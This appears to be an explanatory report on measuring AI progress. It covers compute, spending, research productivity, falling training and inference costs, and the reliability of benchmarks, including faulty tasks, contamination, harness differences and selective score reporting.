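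OpenAI could presumably have done even better by applying these techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks this would have needed more experiments and training data than OpenAI had time for while Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding.

All of this concerns only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on research compute was growing, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, although Epoch AI calls these figures quite uncertain. Someone who tracked only the final run would have thought OpenAI was scaling back. In another analysis, Epoch AI finds that final runs account for a small share of research compute spending at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Their share of the computation performed is probably somewhat larger, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, while researchers fix bugs or restart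 failed jobs.

It isn't always clear what to count as a model's training compute. If a developer uses a large model to write training material for a smaller one, the smaller model's total could reasonably include or exclude the large model's compute. DeepSeek did something similar when it used an R1 model to teach V3 to reason.

Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra has since come out, but outsiders can't easily check the prediction because there appears to be no public estimate of its training compute. The same is true of other closed models of 2026, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5.1. When a developer discloses almost nothing, Epoch AI can estimate a model's training compute from how much other models with similar benchmark scores needed. But nobody can use that estimate as evidence that more compute produces higher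 scores, because the method assumes that it does.

### Spending and clusters

A headline about AI spending may refer to a cloud company building data centres, an AI developer paying to use them, or the cost of training one model. The largest cloud companies' capital spending (money spent on buildings and equipment that last for years) quadrupled in the three years from GPT-4's release to the first quarter of 2026, growing about 1.6 times a year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects from this trend that it will reach $770 billion in 2026. So the investors who sold Nvidia shares because they expected cheap training to reduce demand for chips have been wrong so far.

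This growth may not last. The 26 June issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle is on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the end of 2026. Most of them have begun to raise outside money for AI infrastructure or are considering it.

Developers' spending on compute is growing faster. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. That is about equal to its projected total expenses for all of 2025.

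Much of this spending buys compute to serve customers, though people often treat it as money for research. A company whose product becomes popular has to buy more chips even if its research stays the same size, and Anthropic bought more partly because demand for its models was growing quickly. METR concluded that growth in compute did not cause the recent speed-up at Anthropic. Adding developers' spending to cloud companies' spending counts many chips twice, because developers rent chips that the cloud companies have bought.

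The size of a cluster is harder to hide than a budget because data centres need so much electricity. Epoch AI estimates a cluster's power draw by multiplying the number of chips by the power each one uses, then by 1.82 for the rest of the server and 1.08 for cooling and other losses in the building. An H100 uses 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need

100,000 × 700 × 1.82 × 1.08 ≈ 138 million watts

An outsider who knows a site's power supply can reverse the calculation to estimate how many chips it has. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues wrote that the largest companies' training clusters had tens or even hundreds of thousands of chips, compared with the 2,048 used to train DeepSeek-V3.

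A large cluster doesn't necessarily mean a large training run, because its owner can divide it between experiments, training and serving customers, or rent it to a competitor. SpaceX, which develops its own AI models, rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

### Headcount and research productivity

Headcount is the number of people an organisation employs, or the number who do research there. Outsiders estimate it from company statements, staff profiles and job advertisements. Epoch AI keeps a daily archive of the jobs that OpenAI and Anthropic advertise. A rise in total headcount is weak evidence of more research, because a growing company also hires salespeople and lawyers.

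The number of researchers is more useful when we compare it with the progress they make. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues did this for several industries in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They defined

research productivity = rate of progress / effective researchers

Suppose a laboratory with 250 researchers improves its models by 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A few years later it has 1,000 researchers, and its models still improve by 14 points a year. A chart of the index shows a straight line, but the laboratory's productivity has fallen to a quarter of what it was, from 14/250 = 0.056 points per researcher per year to 14/1,000 = 0.014.

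Bloom and colleagues found this pattern in computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip had doubled about every two years for decades, but by the end of their data, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Later researchers may have been just as able but had harder ideas left to find, because the easier ones had been used up. If AI research is similar, a steady rate of progress may require hiring at a pace that no company can sustain.

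The definition counts "effective" researchers because people are only part of the research effort. Bloom and colleagues calculated this number by dividing total research spending by the wage of a skilled worker. If an AI researcher costs $1 million a year, a laboratory that spends $1 billion on salaries and $9 billion on research compute has 10,000 effective researchers, though it employs only 1,000. Leaving out the compute could make productivity appear to rise when the laboratory has only bought more chips.

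This approach can't distinguish research getting harder from staff using their compute badly, since both lower productivity. The fourfold fall in the example is also correct only if 14 points represent equal progress at both dates, which depends on how the index works.

### The capital share

If machines are taking over AI research, we would expect laboratories to spend more of their research money on machines. The capital share measures this:

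capital share = spending on compute and other equipment / total research spending

A laboratory that spends $400 million on researchers and $600 million on compute has a capital share of 60%. If salaries stay at $400 million while compute rises to $3.6 billion, the share becomes 90%. It would be 90% whether the extra compute runs agents that have taken over writing code and designing experiments from people, or trains larger models while the same people do the same jobs as before.

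The capital share can also fall while agents take on more of the work, if chips get cheaper or researchers negotiate higher pay. Headcount is similarly unreliable as a measure of automation. A laboratory that automates research may shrink its staff, or it may hire more people because each one can now supervise several agents.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends using several measures together, including the capital share, the number of researchers and how a company divides its compute among uses. Knowing how much compute goes to agents doing research would help distinguish automation from larger training runs.

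Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers was doubling roughly every month. This spending tracks automation more closely than total compute does, but at that rate it would grow about 4,000 times in a year, so the trend can't continue for long. Higher spending also doesn't show how much useful research the agents did, since researchers may give them jobs that nobody would have paid a person to do.

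Outsiders can rarely calculate the capital share. Epoch AI looked for companies whose spending it could divide into compute, staff and other costs, and found enough data for only three: Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai. It inferred Anthropic's total expenses in 2025, $9.7 billion, from the company's projected revenue and losses. It attributed $4.1 billion of this to training models, but couldn't separate the cost of staff. Chan and colleagues think companies could track their own capital share fairly easily. Because the figures are commercially sensitive, they suggest that companies report them to governments in confidence, and that governments might publish only industry-wide totals.

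## Is the same capability getting cheaper?

Spending on AI can rise even while each dollar buys more. Researchers therefore fix a level of performance, such as a test score, and track what it takes to reach that level as methods improve. They may measure the compute needed to train a model, the time training takes on given hardware, or the price of running the finished model. The evidence points to large falls in all three, but estimates of the yearly rate of decline can differ by a factor of ten or more.

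Halving the compute needed to reach a given accuracy means the same thing at any level of accuracy, but equal gains in accuracy can represent different amounts of progress. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, point out that raising accuracy from 94.99% to 99.99% is much more impressive than raising it from 89% to 94%, although both gains are five points.

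### Less training compute for the same result

*Algorithmic efficiency* measures how little compute is needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Hernandez and Brown chose the level of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the modern wave of interest in neural networks. Their copy of AlexNet had the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of ImageNet's test pictures. They calculated the compute each later network needed to match that accuracy by multiplying its operations per picture by the number of pictures it had to process.

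By 2019 the most efficient network needed 22 times fewer passes through the pictures and half as many operations per pass, so it took 44 times less compute. Efficiency had doubled every 16 months, a 1.7-fold gain each year. At the pace of Moore's law, hardware would have improved 11-fold over the same seven years.

The figure of 44 depends on when AlexNet's training stops. The network had reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes, and the other 28 added 0.3 points. If its creators had stopped at 62, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a 30-fold gain.

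Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024, *Algorithmic progress in language models*) fitted a statistical model to over 200 language-model test results from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. This means efficiency improved by a factor of 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3, which is the usual basis for saying that it improves about threefold a year.

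More recent estimates are further apart. In December 2025, Epoch AI put the rate at a factor of about 6 per year, with a range of 1 to 50. Estimates of catch-up progress, meaning the fall in the compute needed to match an earlier model's capabilities, range from a factor of 16 to a factor of 60 per year.

These differences compound quickly. Suppose a training run costs $100 million today and the price of chips stays the same. Two years later, a run that reaches the same level would cost

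$100 million / 3² ≈ $11 million at 3 times a year

$100 million / 6² ≈ $2.8 million at 6 times a year

It would cost $100 million at one end of Epoch AI's range and $40,000 at the other. With a range that wide, we can't estimate how long a capability will be limited to a few rich companies.

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the disagreement comes from model size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares modern training methods with the LSTM, an older design for language models. The modern methods are about 8 times as efficient for models trained with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, and may be 20 times as efficient at 10¹⁶ FLOP. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Hans Gundlach puts the gain at 155 times for 10¹⁸ FLOP.

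A 155-fold gain from 2012 to 2023 averages 1.6 times a year. If the compute needed halved every eight months, as Ho and colleagues found, the gain over the same period would be more than 90,000-fold. Both could be roughly right, because leading models use millions of times more compute than 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the same inventions may have reduced the compute they need by a much larger factor.

If so, algorithmic progress depends partly on compute. Developers who stopped building larger clusters would probably see slower efficiency gains too, since some of those gains appear only at scale. The gains are also uneven, so an average of three times a year may not match the gain in any actual year. At 2023 levels of compute, the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, accounts for 72% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest comes from a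 better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

Estimates also differ in whether they include improvements in training text. The NanoGPT speedrun, the public contest in which METR tested six AI models, keeps the text fixed. From its records, Gundlach estimates a gain of 1.6 times a year between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.2 times if he includes better choice and use of text. When the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, he matched its score on one test with under 10 billion tokens, compared with an estimated 100 billion for the original. Some of this reduction came from not training repeatedly on the same text. Gundlach also warns that the newer text may simply resemble that test more closely.

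The highest estimates are for matching an existing model, which is easier than building the first model with that capability. A developer trying to catch up knows the goal is reachable, can copy published methods, and can train on the older model's answers without paying for the compute that produced them. Costs may therefore fall very fast for followers while leading developers improve much more slowly.

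### Time to reach a target

Contests set a task and a target score, then record how quickly or cheaply entrants reach it. In DawnBench, an early example, entrants trained an image classifier to 92.9% accuracy. Hernandez and Brown report that the cost fell from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year, a factor of 184. They found only a tenfold fall in the FLOP needed for the same accuracy, so most of the saving must have come from other sources, such as newer chips, cheaper cloud computing and running chips closer to their peak speed.

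MLPerf, an industry contest, measures how long a computer system takes to train a given model to a given quality. It is useful for comparing hardware, but a record time may only reflect a bigger cluster.

The NanoGPT speedrun avoids that problem by having everyone use eight H100 chips. Participants race to train a small, 124-million-parameter language model until it predicts unseen text with a set accuracy. *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* (METR, 2026) classifies the first 77 records, which together cut the training time by a factor of 31 in 22 months, or a factor of about 6.5 per year.

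Gundlach's figure of 1.6 times a year comes from nearly the same total gain, spread over the seven years since GPT-2 appeared. He starts there because the contest began with a model of GPT-2's design and much of the early work brought it up to date. METR divides the total into three factors that multiply together: 6.7 from ideas that contestants imported directly from existing papers and software, 3.0 from ideas they adapted, and only 1.6 from ideas they invented. The speedrun therefore shows rapid catch-up when measured from 2024, but fairly slow research progress when measured from 2019.

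Anthropic gives its own models a similar job, speeding up code that trains a small language model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. This is good evidence that the newer model is better at optimising code. It doesn't mean Anthropic can train its models 52 times more cheaply, since its engineers have presumably already removed much of the waste from the code they use every day.

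How much a model speeds up code depends heavily on how much waste the starting code contains. In METR's speedrun test, Opus 4.8 started from heavily optimised code and sped it up by only about 1.5%. A speedup is easier to interpret next to a human result. According to *Metrics of Agent Ability* (METR, 2026), Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5 gives a human result for each of a series of research tasks, along with the time a person needed to achieve it, such as 8 or 40 hours. METR has also piloted a version in which people do the work with AI help. It gave participants eight hours to speed up a training script and randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6.

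A narrow target that many people have optimised for years can mislead in other ways. The record leaves out the ideas that failed, and the winning tricks may be in an AI model's training data. Some tricks work only at one model size. The speedrun's founder, Keller Jordan, has said that some of its innovations are unlikely to help larger models, although one of them, a training method called Muon, was later used to train the much larger Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. As the runs get shorter, fixed steps such as loading data take up a larger share of the time, so later records depend more on details that hardly matter in a two-month run.

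Even a gain that carried over fully would make only one part of AI development cheaper. METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) adds that when AI systems improve such programs, it is hard to tell how much human effort the same improvements would have taken.

### The price of running a model

Developers usually charge for a model by the token. What a user pays for a finished task is

cost per task = price per token × tokens per task

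Many newer models reason at length before they answer, so the price per token can fall while the cost of a task rises. In this invented example, the token price falls tenfold but the new model uses twenty times as many tokens:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $1 |
| Tokens per attempt | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| Cost per attempt | $0.10 | $0.20 |
| Success rate | 20% | 80% |
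| Cost per success | $0.50 | $0.25 |

The new model costs twice as much per attempt but succeeds four times as often, so a user who can spot failures at no cost and try again pays half as much for each success. A user who has to check every answer by hand saves even more, because there are fewer wrong answers to check.

Token prices can also make AI look more expensive when the same capability is getting cheaper. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* compares two models that each solved about 27% of the FrontierMath problems. In April 2025 o4-mini needed 43 million tokens, and in December GPT-5.2 needed 5 million. The total cost fell only about threefold, so each token must have cost nearly three times as much.

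Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, applied this approach to three benchmarks covering science questions, competition maths and software engineering. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by its price per token at the time, taking old prices from archived web pages. They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

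To separate better methods from other causes of falling prices, Gundlach and colleagues looked at models that anyone can download and run. Many companies compete to offer these models, so their prices should be close to the cost of running them. After allowing for cheaper hardware, the researchers attributed about a threefold fall in price each year to better algorithms. This is close to the threefold figure for training, but the two figures measure different things, and the agreement may be a coincidence.

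The rates vary widely around the average. On the science questions, the cost of reaching the highest range of scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell by a factor of only 1.7. The software result is based on 19 models. When Gundlach and colleagues included models that were not among the best value of their time, the falls were about half as large.

They also found that running the best models on these benchmarks cost 3 to 18 times more each year. Matching last year's best score gets cheaper, but setting a new best score costs more each year because developers use larger models and longer reasoning. On the science questions, about half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending.

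An agent's bill can rise because it spends more on the same job or because it takes on larger jobs, and *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use* separates the two. If an agent moves from a job that would take a person four hours to one that would take forty, and its bill rises from $40 to $400, its cost relative to the person's stays the same. If the bill rises to $400 for the same four-hour job, the agent loses most of its price advantage.

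### How fast are prices falling?

In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that the price of AI was falling by a factor of 13 a year. This estimate tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score with any model, reasoning setting and token budget. But *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds that the price per token at constant quality fell by only about 40% a year (a factor of 1.7) between January 2025 and July 2026.

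Zhu used 4,605 benchmark scores to place hundreds of models on one scale of capability, then estimated how the price of a given capability changed from month to month. Nearly all of the fall in price came from new models that offered more capability for a similar price. Prices of models already on sale fell by only about 7% a year. Half of the fall came in February and September 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 and the small versions of GPT-5 entered the data. The estimated price did not fall from January to July 2026.

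| Estimate | What it follows | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Cheapest way to reach a score | Since 2023 | 13 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a benchmark score, best-value models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 times |
| Zhu | Token price at a given capability, all models on sale | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 times (1.1 to 2.4) |

The first two figures are for a customer who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough. Zhu's figure gives every model the same weight, including expensive ones that few people may still buy, and doesn't account for how many tokens a task needs. These differences don't explain the whole gap. When Zhu followed only the cheapest models above a fixed capability level, their token prices fell by 37% or 57% a year, depending on the level. Both levels were ordinary by 2026 standards. Gundlach and colleagues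 also found that prices fell slowly at the low end of capability, so the choice of level may explain some of the remaining gap.

Zhu's estimate also has weaknesses. It uses list prices, and large customers often get discounts. Six of the ten benchmarks that anchor the scale show signs that newer models may have trained on the questions. Removing those six barely changes the models' ranking, but it shrinks the estimated price fall to about 30% a year, and under Zhu's main method the data no longer rule out a price rise.

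An earlier version of the paper, from August 2026, reported a faster fall in the price per token and a fall in the price per completed task. Zhu then found that the change in the final month reflected a switch from archived prices to live ones, and withdrew the per-task result. The data contain only one count of tokens per task for each model, from the summer of 2026, so they can't show whether the price of a task rose or fell. This doesn't contradict Epoch AI's estimate of 13 times, because Zhu had per-task prices for only 14 of the 87 models behind it.

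### Scores as a function of spending

A system can often score higher with a larger budget. METR treats performance as a curve, *s*(*x*), where *x* is the amount spent and *s* is the resulting score. A typical benchmark result is one point on this curve.

One point on the curve of score against budget is enough if the curve soon goes flat, because any reasonable budget then gives about the same score. Many curves keep rising, which leaves no natural point at which to report a single score. AlphaCode, a system for competitive programming, solved almost no problems with one attempt at each, over 15% with 1,000 attempts and over 30% with a million.

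Two systems' curves of score against cost can also cross. Suppose system A scores 40% at $1 a task and 45% at $100, while system B scores 30% and 70% at the same prices. A company with millions of small jobs should choose A, and a laboratory with one valuable problem should choose B. A ranking based only on $1 runs would put A first and would not show that B can solve tasks A can't solve at either price.

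Reporting the cost of a fixed score, as the price studies do, has the opposite weakness. It works well when new models do the same tasks for less money. But if the old model could never reach the score at any cost, the improvement can't be expressed as a price drop. METR cites evidence that newer models improve mainly by solving tasks that older ones couldn't and by failing less often, and less by becoming more efficient. Price trends alone would leave out much of that progress.

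Human performance can also be plotted against spending. On most tasks, METR expects agents to do better at small budgets and people to do better at large ones, because people gain more from extra time. The budget at which the two curves cross is the *expenditure horizon*, above which a person is the better choice. Once agents do better at every budget, the curves no longer cross, but the ratio of the human cost to the agent's cost for the same score can still be calculated.

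A score read partway through a long run can understate what a small budget buys, because an agent that knows it has $1,000 may plan differently from one that expects to stop at $10. The spending plotted on these curves should cover everything the work requires, such as computing time for experiments as well as the model's tokens. OpenAI published such a curve for the unit distance conjecture, showing how the chance of solving the problem changed with the amount of compute. Other mathematicians can use it to estimate roughly what a similar attempt would cost.

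## When does a benchmark score stand for a real ability?

Most claims about AI progress rest on benchmarks. A developer reports one percentage for dozens or hundreds of tasks, and readers take it as a measure of an ability such as coding or mathematics. But the percentage can change when the ability hasn't, because it also depends on the choice of tasks, the marking rule, whether the model saw the answers in training, the harness and budget used in the test, and which result gets published.

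### From an ability to a set of tasks

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability people take it to measure. GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, is supposed to test multi-step reasoning, but a model is marked only on its final number. A model that reasons well can still get a problem wrong by misreading it or making an arithmetic mistake, and one that reasons badly can get it right by remembering a similar problem. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school maths, but think its creators should have explained how it relates to logical reasoning more broadly.

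Bean and colleagues searched six leading conferences for papers from 2018 to 2024 that introduced a benchmark for language models, and 29 experts examined 445 of them. About 78% of the papers defined the ability they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions, such as that of "harmlessness", were contested. Only 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. These figures are rough, since agreement between two reviewers of the same paper averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

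About 39% of the benchmarks took at least some of their tasks from whatever was easily available. This can distort a test in ways nobody intended. For example, AIME is a maths competition that bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model with a high AIME score may therefore fail on the same kinds of problem with larger numbers.

A benchmark score is more likely to stand for a real ability if the benchmark's designers define that ability narrowly, study why models fail, and compare the results with other tests. Scores on a good coding test should correlate more strongly with scores on other coding tests than with scores on tests of other abilities. This standard is hard to meet because, according to Epoch AI, benchmark scores are highly correlated even across different subjects. The cause may be a general ability, or developers may be buying training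 data for every subject at once. Either way, a higher score on a reasoning test is weak evidence that reasoning in particular has improved.

Models can also reach the right answer by a route the problem's author didn't foresee. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a problem that no model had solved before GPT-5.4 Pro. The model appeared to have found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Finding the preprint took real skill, but the problem was meant to test a different one.

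### Faulty tasks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks in which a model fixes faults in real software. The model gets a description of the fault and the code from before a programmer fixed it, and hidden tests check whether the model's own fix works. Three experts checked each task when OpenAI assembled the set in 2024. After the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slow progress.

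OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers examined each task, and 59.4% of the tasks turned out to have serious faults. The most common fault was that the hidden tests required a detail missing from the task description. In one task, a working fix failed unless it named a new function `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description. In another, the tests checked three problems that the original programmer had fixed at once, although the description mentioned only one of them.

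OpenAI found faults in 59.4% of the tasks it checked, but it had picked those tasks because they were the most likely to be faulty. The 82 faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500. If all 82 were impossible to solve without inside knowledge, the highest score a model could earn without it would be about 84%. The best models were already at 80.9%, so much of the slowdown in scores may have come from the test.

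OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing it too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks. After AI agents re-examined these, a researcher made the final judgment that 200 were broken. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task, and the count was 249. The engineers did not review the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true number may be higher.

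The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. No model could score above 70% if the broken 30% of tasks were all impossible to pass, so some of them must be passable. The engineers judged that in 9.4% of all tasks, the main fault was lax tests that an incomplete fix could pass. Models may also have guessed the unstated requirements, or seen the original fixes in training. Because some faults raise scores and others lower them, users can't tell whether a score is too high or too low.

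Expert authors make mistakes too. Professional mathematicians write and check the problems in FrontierMath, but in May 2026 Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. After people had checked the flags, Epoch AI released a second version in June, with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, or 42% of the original 350, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

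| Benchmark | What the auditors examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 tasks, chosen because o3 often failed them | 59.4% of the 138 faulty |
| SWE-bench Pro | All 731 by automated filter, then 286 by agents and engineers | 27% or 34% of the 731 broken |
| FrontierMath | All 350 by AI-assisted review, then human review | Errors in 42% of the 350 |

The correction raised FrontierMath scores but left the rankings broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposted Epoch AI's summary. This is to be expected, since every model that solves a problem loses the same mark when the answer key is wrong. Faulty tasks undermine claims about a level of ability ("AI can solve half of these problems") more than claims about which of two models is better.

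AI has made benchmark audits much cheaper, but an audit that starts from the tasks models fail will miss the tasks they pass for the wrong reason. OpenAI also sells models that are scored on these tests, so it would be better for someone else to choose which benchmarks to retire.

### Sampling error

Even a benchmark with no faults is only a sample of the tasks its authors could have written. Suppose a model would solve a fraction *p* of all such tasks. On *n* of them, chosen at random, its score has a standard error of

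√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

About 95% of the time, the score will be within 1.96 standard errors of *p*. FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, now has 43 problems. Near a score of 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/43) ≈ 0.076, which gives a margin of about 15 points either way. With 500 problems, the margin would be about 4 points.

When we compare two models, both scores contain this error. If the errors are independent, the margin of error for the difference between the scores is √2 times the margin for a single score.

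| Number of tasks | Margin for one score near 50% | Margin for the gap between two models |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | ±15 points | ±21 points |
| 295 | ±5.7 points | ±8.1 points |
| 500 | ±4.4 points | ±6.2 points |
| 731 | ±3.6 points | ±5.1 points |

By this calculation, two models that score 45% and 60% on a 43-task benchmark may be equally good. On a 500-task benchmark with scores near 50%, a three-point lead could easily be due to chance, but a ten-point lead is unlikely to be.

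If both models attempted the same tasks, we can compare them better by ignoring the tasks that both solved or both failed. Two of the Tier 4 problems are public, and Epoch AI normally tests models on the other 41. GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6% therefore means it solved 40 of the 41, and Claude Fable 5.1's 83% means it solved 34. If Fable 5.1 also failed the problem that Astra missed, the models differ on six problems, all in Astra's favour. If the models were equally good, all six would favour the same model about 3% of the time (2 × 0.5⁶), so Astra's lead is probably real. In 2025, GPT-5 Pro led Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on Tier 4 by only one problem, and Epoch AI rightly said the difference was not statistically significant.

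Developers could publish error bars with every score with almost no extra work. Only 16% of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used any estimate of uncertainty or statistical test to compare results. But the formula for error bars assumes a random sample of independent tasks. The original SWE-bench took its tasks from just 12 software projects, so a model that handles one project well gains on many tasks at once, and the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. Error bars also don't account for wrong answer keys or for answers that were in the model's training data.

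### Questions the model has seen

*Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. SWE-bench tasks come from public code that many developers train on. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The hidden tests for one task required a new setting called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that this setting had been added around version 4.1 of the software. Remembering the original fix helps a model pass tests that require unstated details, so the faults in SWE-bench Verified made its contamination problem worse.

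OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, trying to draw out details they could only have remembered. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Gemini needed only a task's identification number. The experiment shows that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but it didn't measure how many points this added to their scores.

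One remedy is to keep the questions private, as Epoch AI does with most of FrontierMath. But Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, which the public learned only when the company unveiled o3 with a score of just over 25%, compared with below 2% for earlier models. When Epoch AI tested GPT-5.4 Pro, OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions. The model solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had held back. We would expect the opposite if OpenAI had trained the model on the answers, though with so few problems the gap is borderline, and Epoch AI doesn't count it as significant.

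Private questions still pass through the developer's servers whenever someone tests a closed model. Outsiders also can't check them for mistakes, which may be one reason FrontierMath's errors lasted so long.

The other remedy is to write fresh questions. Models do noticeably worse on new problems written to resemble GSM8K's, which suggests that they had partly memorised the originals. Willison reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post by noze, reports that it scored only 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. Memorisation could explain the drop, but the new tasks may also be harder. Open problems, such as those in Adamczewski and Bloom's Erdős set, also avoid leaked answers, because nobody had solved them when the set was chosen.

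### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things, and the score depends on how many actions this takes compared with the number people need. When Astra came out on 3 September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, published two scores for it, 62.7% and 99.9%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores from two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the Provider Adapter harness, its hidden reasoning also carries over from one move to the next, and the software condenses the conversation when it gets too long.

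| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra did far better with no reasoning effort in the second harness than with maximum effort in the first, and at lower cost. In the Standard harness, it also did worse at low effort than at none, so a single row of the table doesn't reliably show how much extra reasoning helps.

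OpenAI had argued for the change in July, saying that a test should use the settings that customers use. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness, and 38.3% with two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again at each move. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record got long.

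ARC Prize keeps its Standard harness, a minimal setup shared by all models, because a like-for-like comparison between companies' models requires the same harness for each. It also believes that a future general AI should be able to solve the games with this setup, deciding for itself what to write down. Both arguments are reasonable, but someone choosing a product should prefer the score from the harness it comes with.

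Many reports instead compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage did this. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large gain. TNW also reports that Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level when run with a harness built by Nvidia. If so, the 99.9% is not evidence that Astra is better at these games than Opus 5.

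ARC Prize now publishes both results with clear labels, along with the code for running the tests. This makes the scores comparable, but the harness can still cause a low score. In early July, a reader could have taken Sol's 7.8% as proof that the model could not learn a new game, when it had been playing without most of its memory.

### Choosing which score to publish

A developer that tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best score will report an inflated one, even if every test is fair. Chatbot Arena, a popular public ranking, allowed this. Visitors to the site type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings. The higher-rated of two models should win more often than it loses, and its share of wins should grow with the gap between their ratings.

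*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the Arena let some companies test several versions privately and withdraw the scores they didn't want. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. To see how much luck was involved, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies were rated 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model were rated 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

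The ratings of the identical copies had a margin of about 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. The best of 27 equally good models would then score about two standard errors above their average, so luck alone would add about 22 points. Real versions also differ in quality, so the gain should be larger. It is unclear how much larger, because the paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. Many of its authors work for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise. They disclose this, and anyone can check their argument that picking the best of many tries inflates a score.

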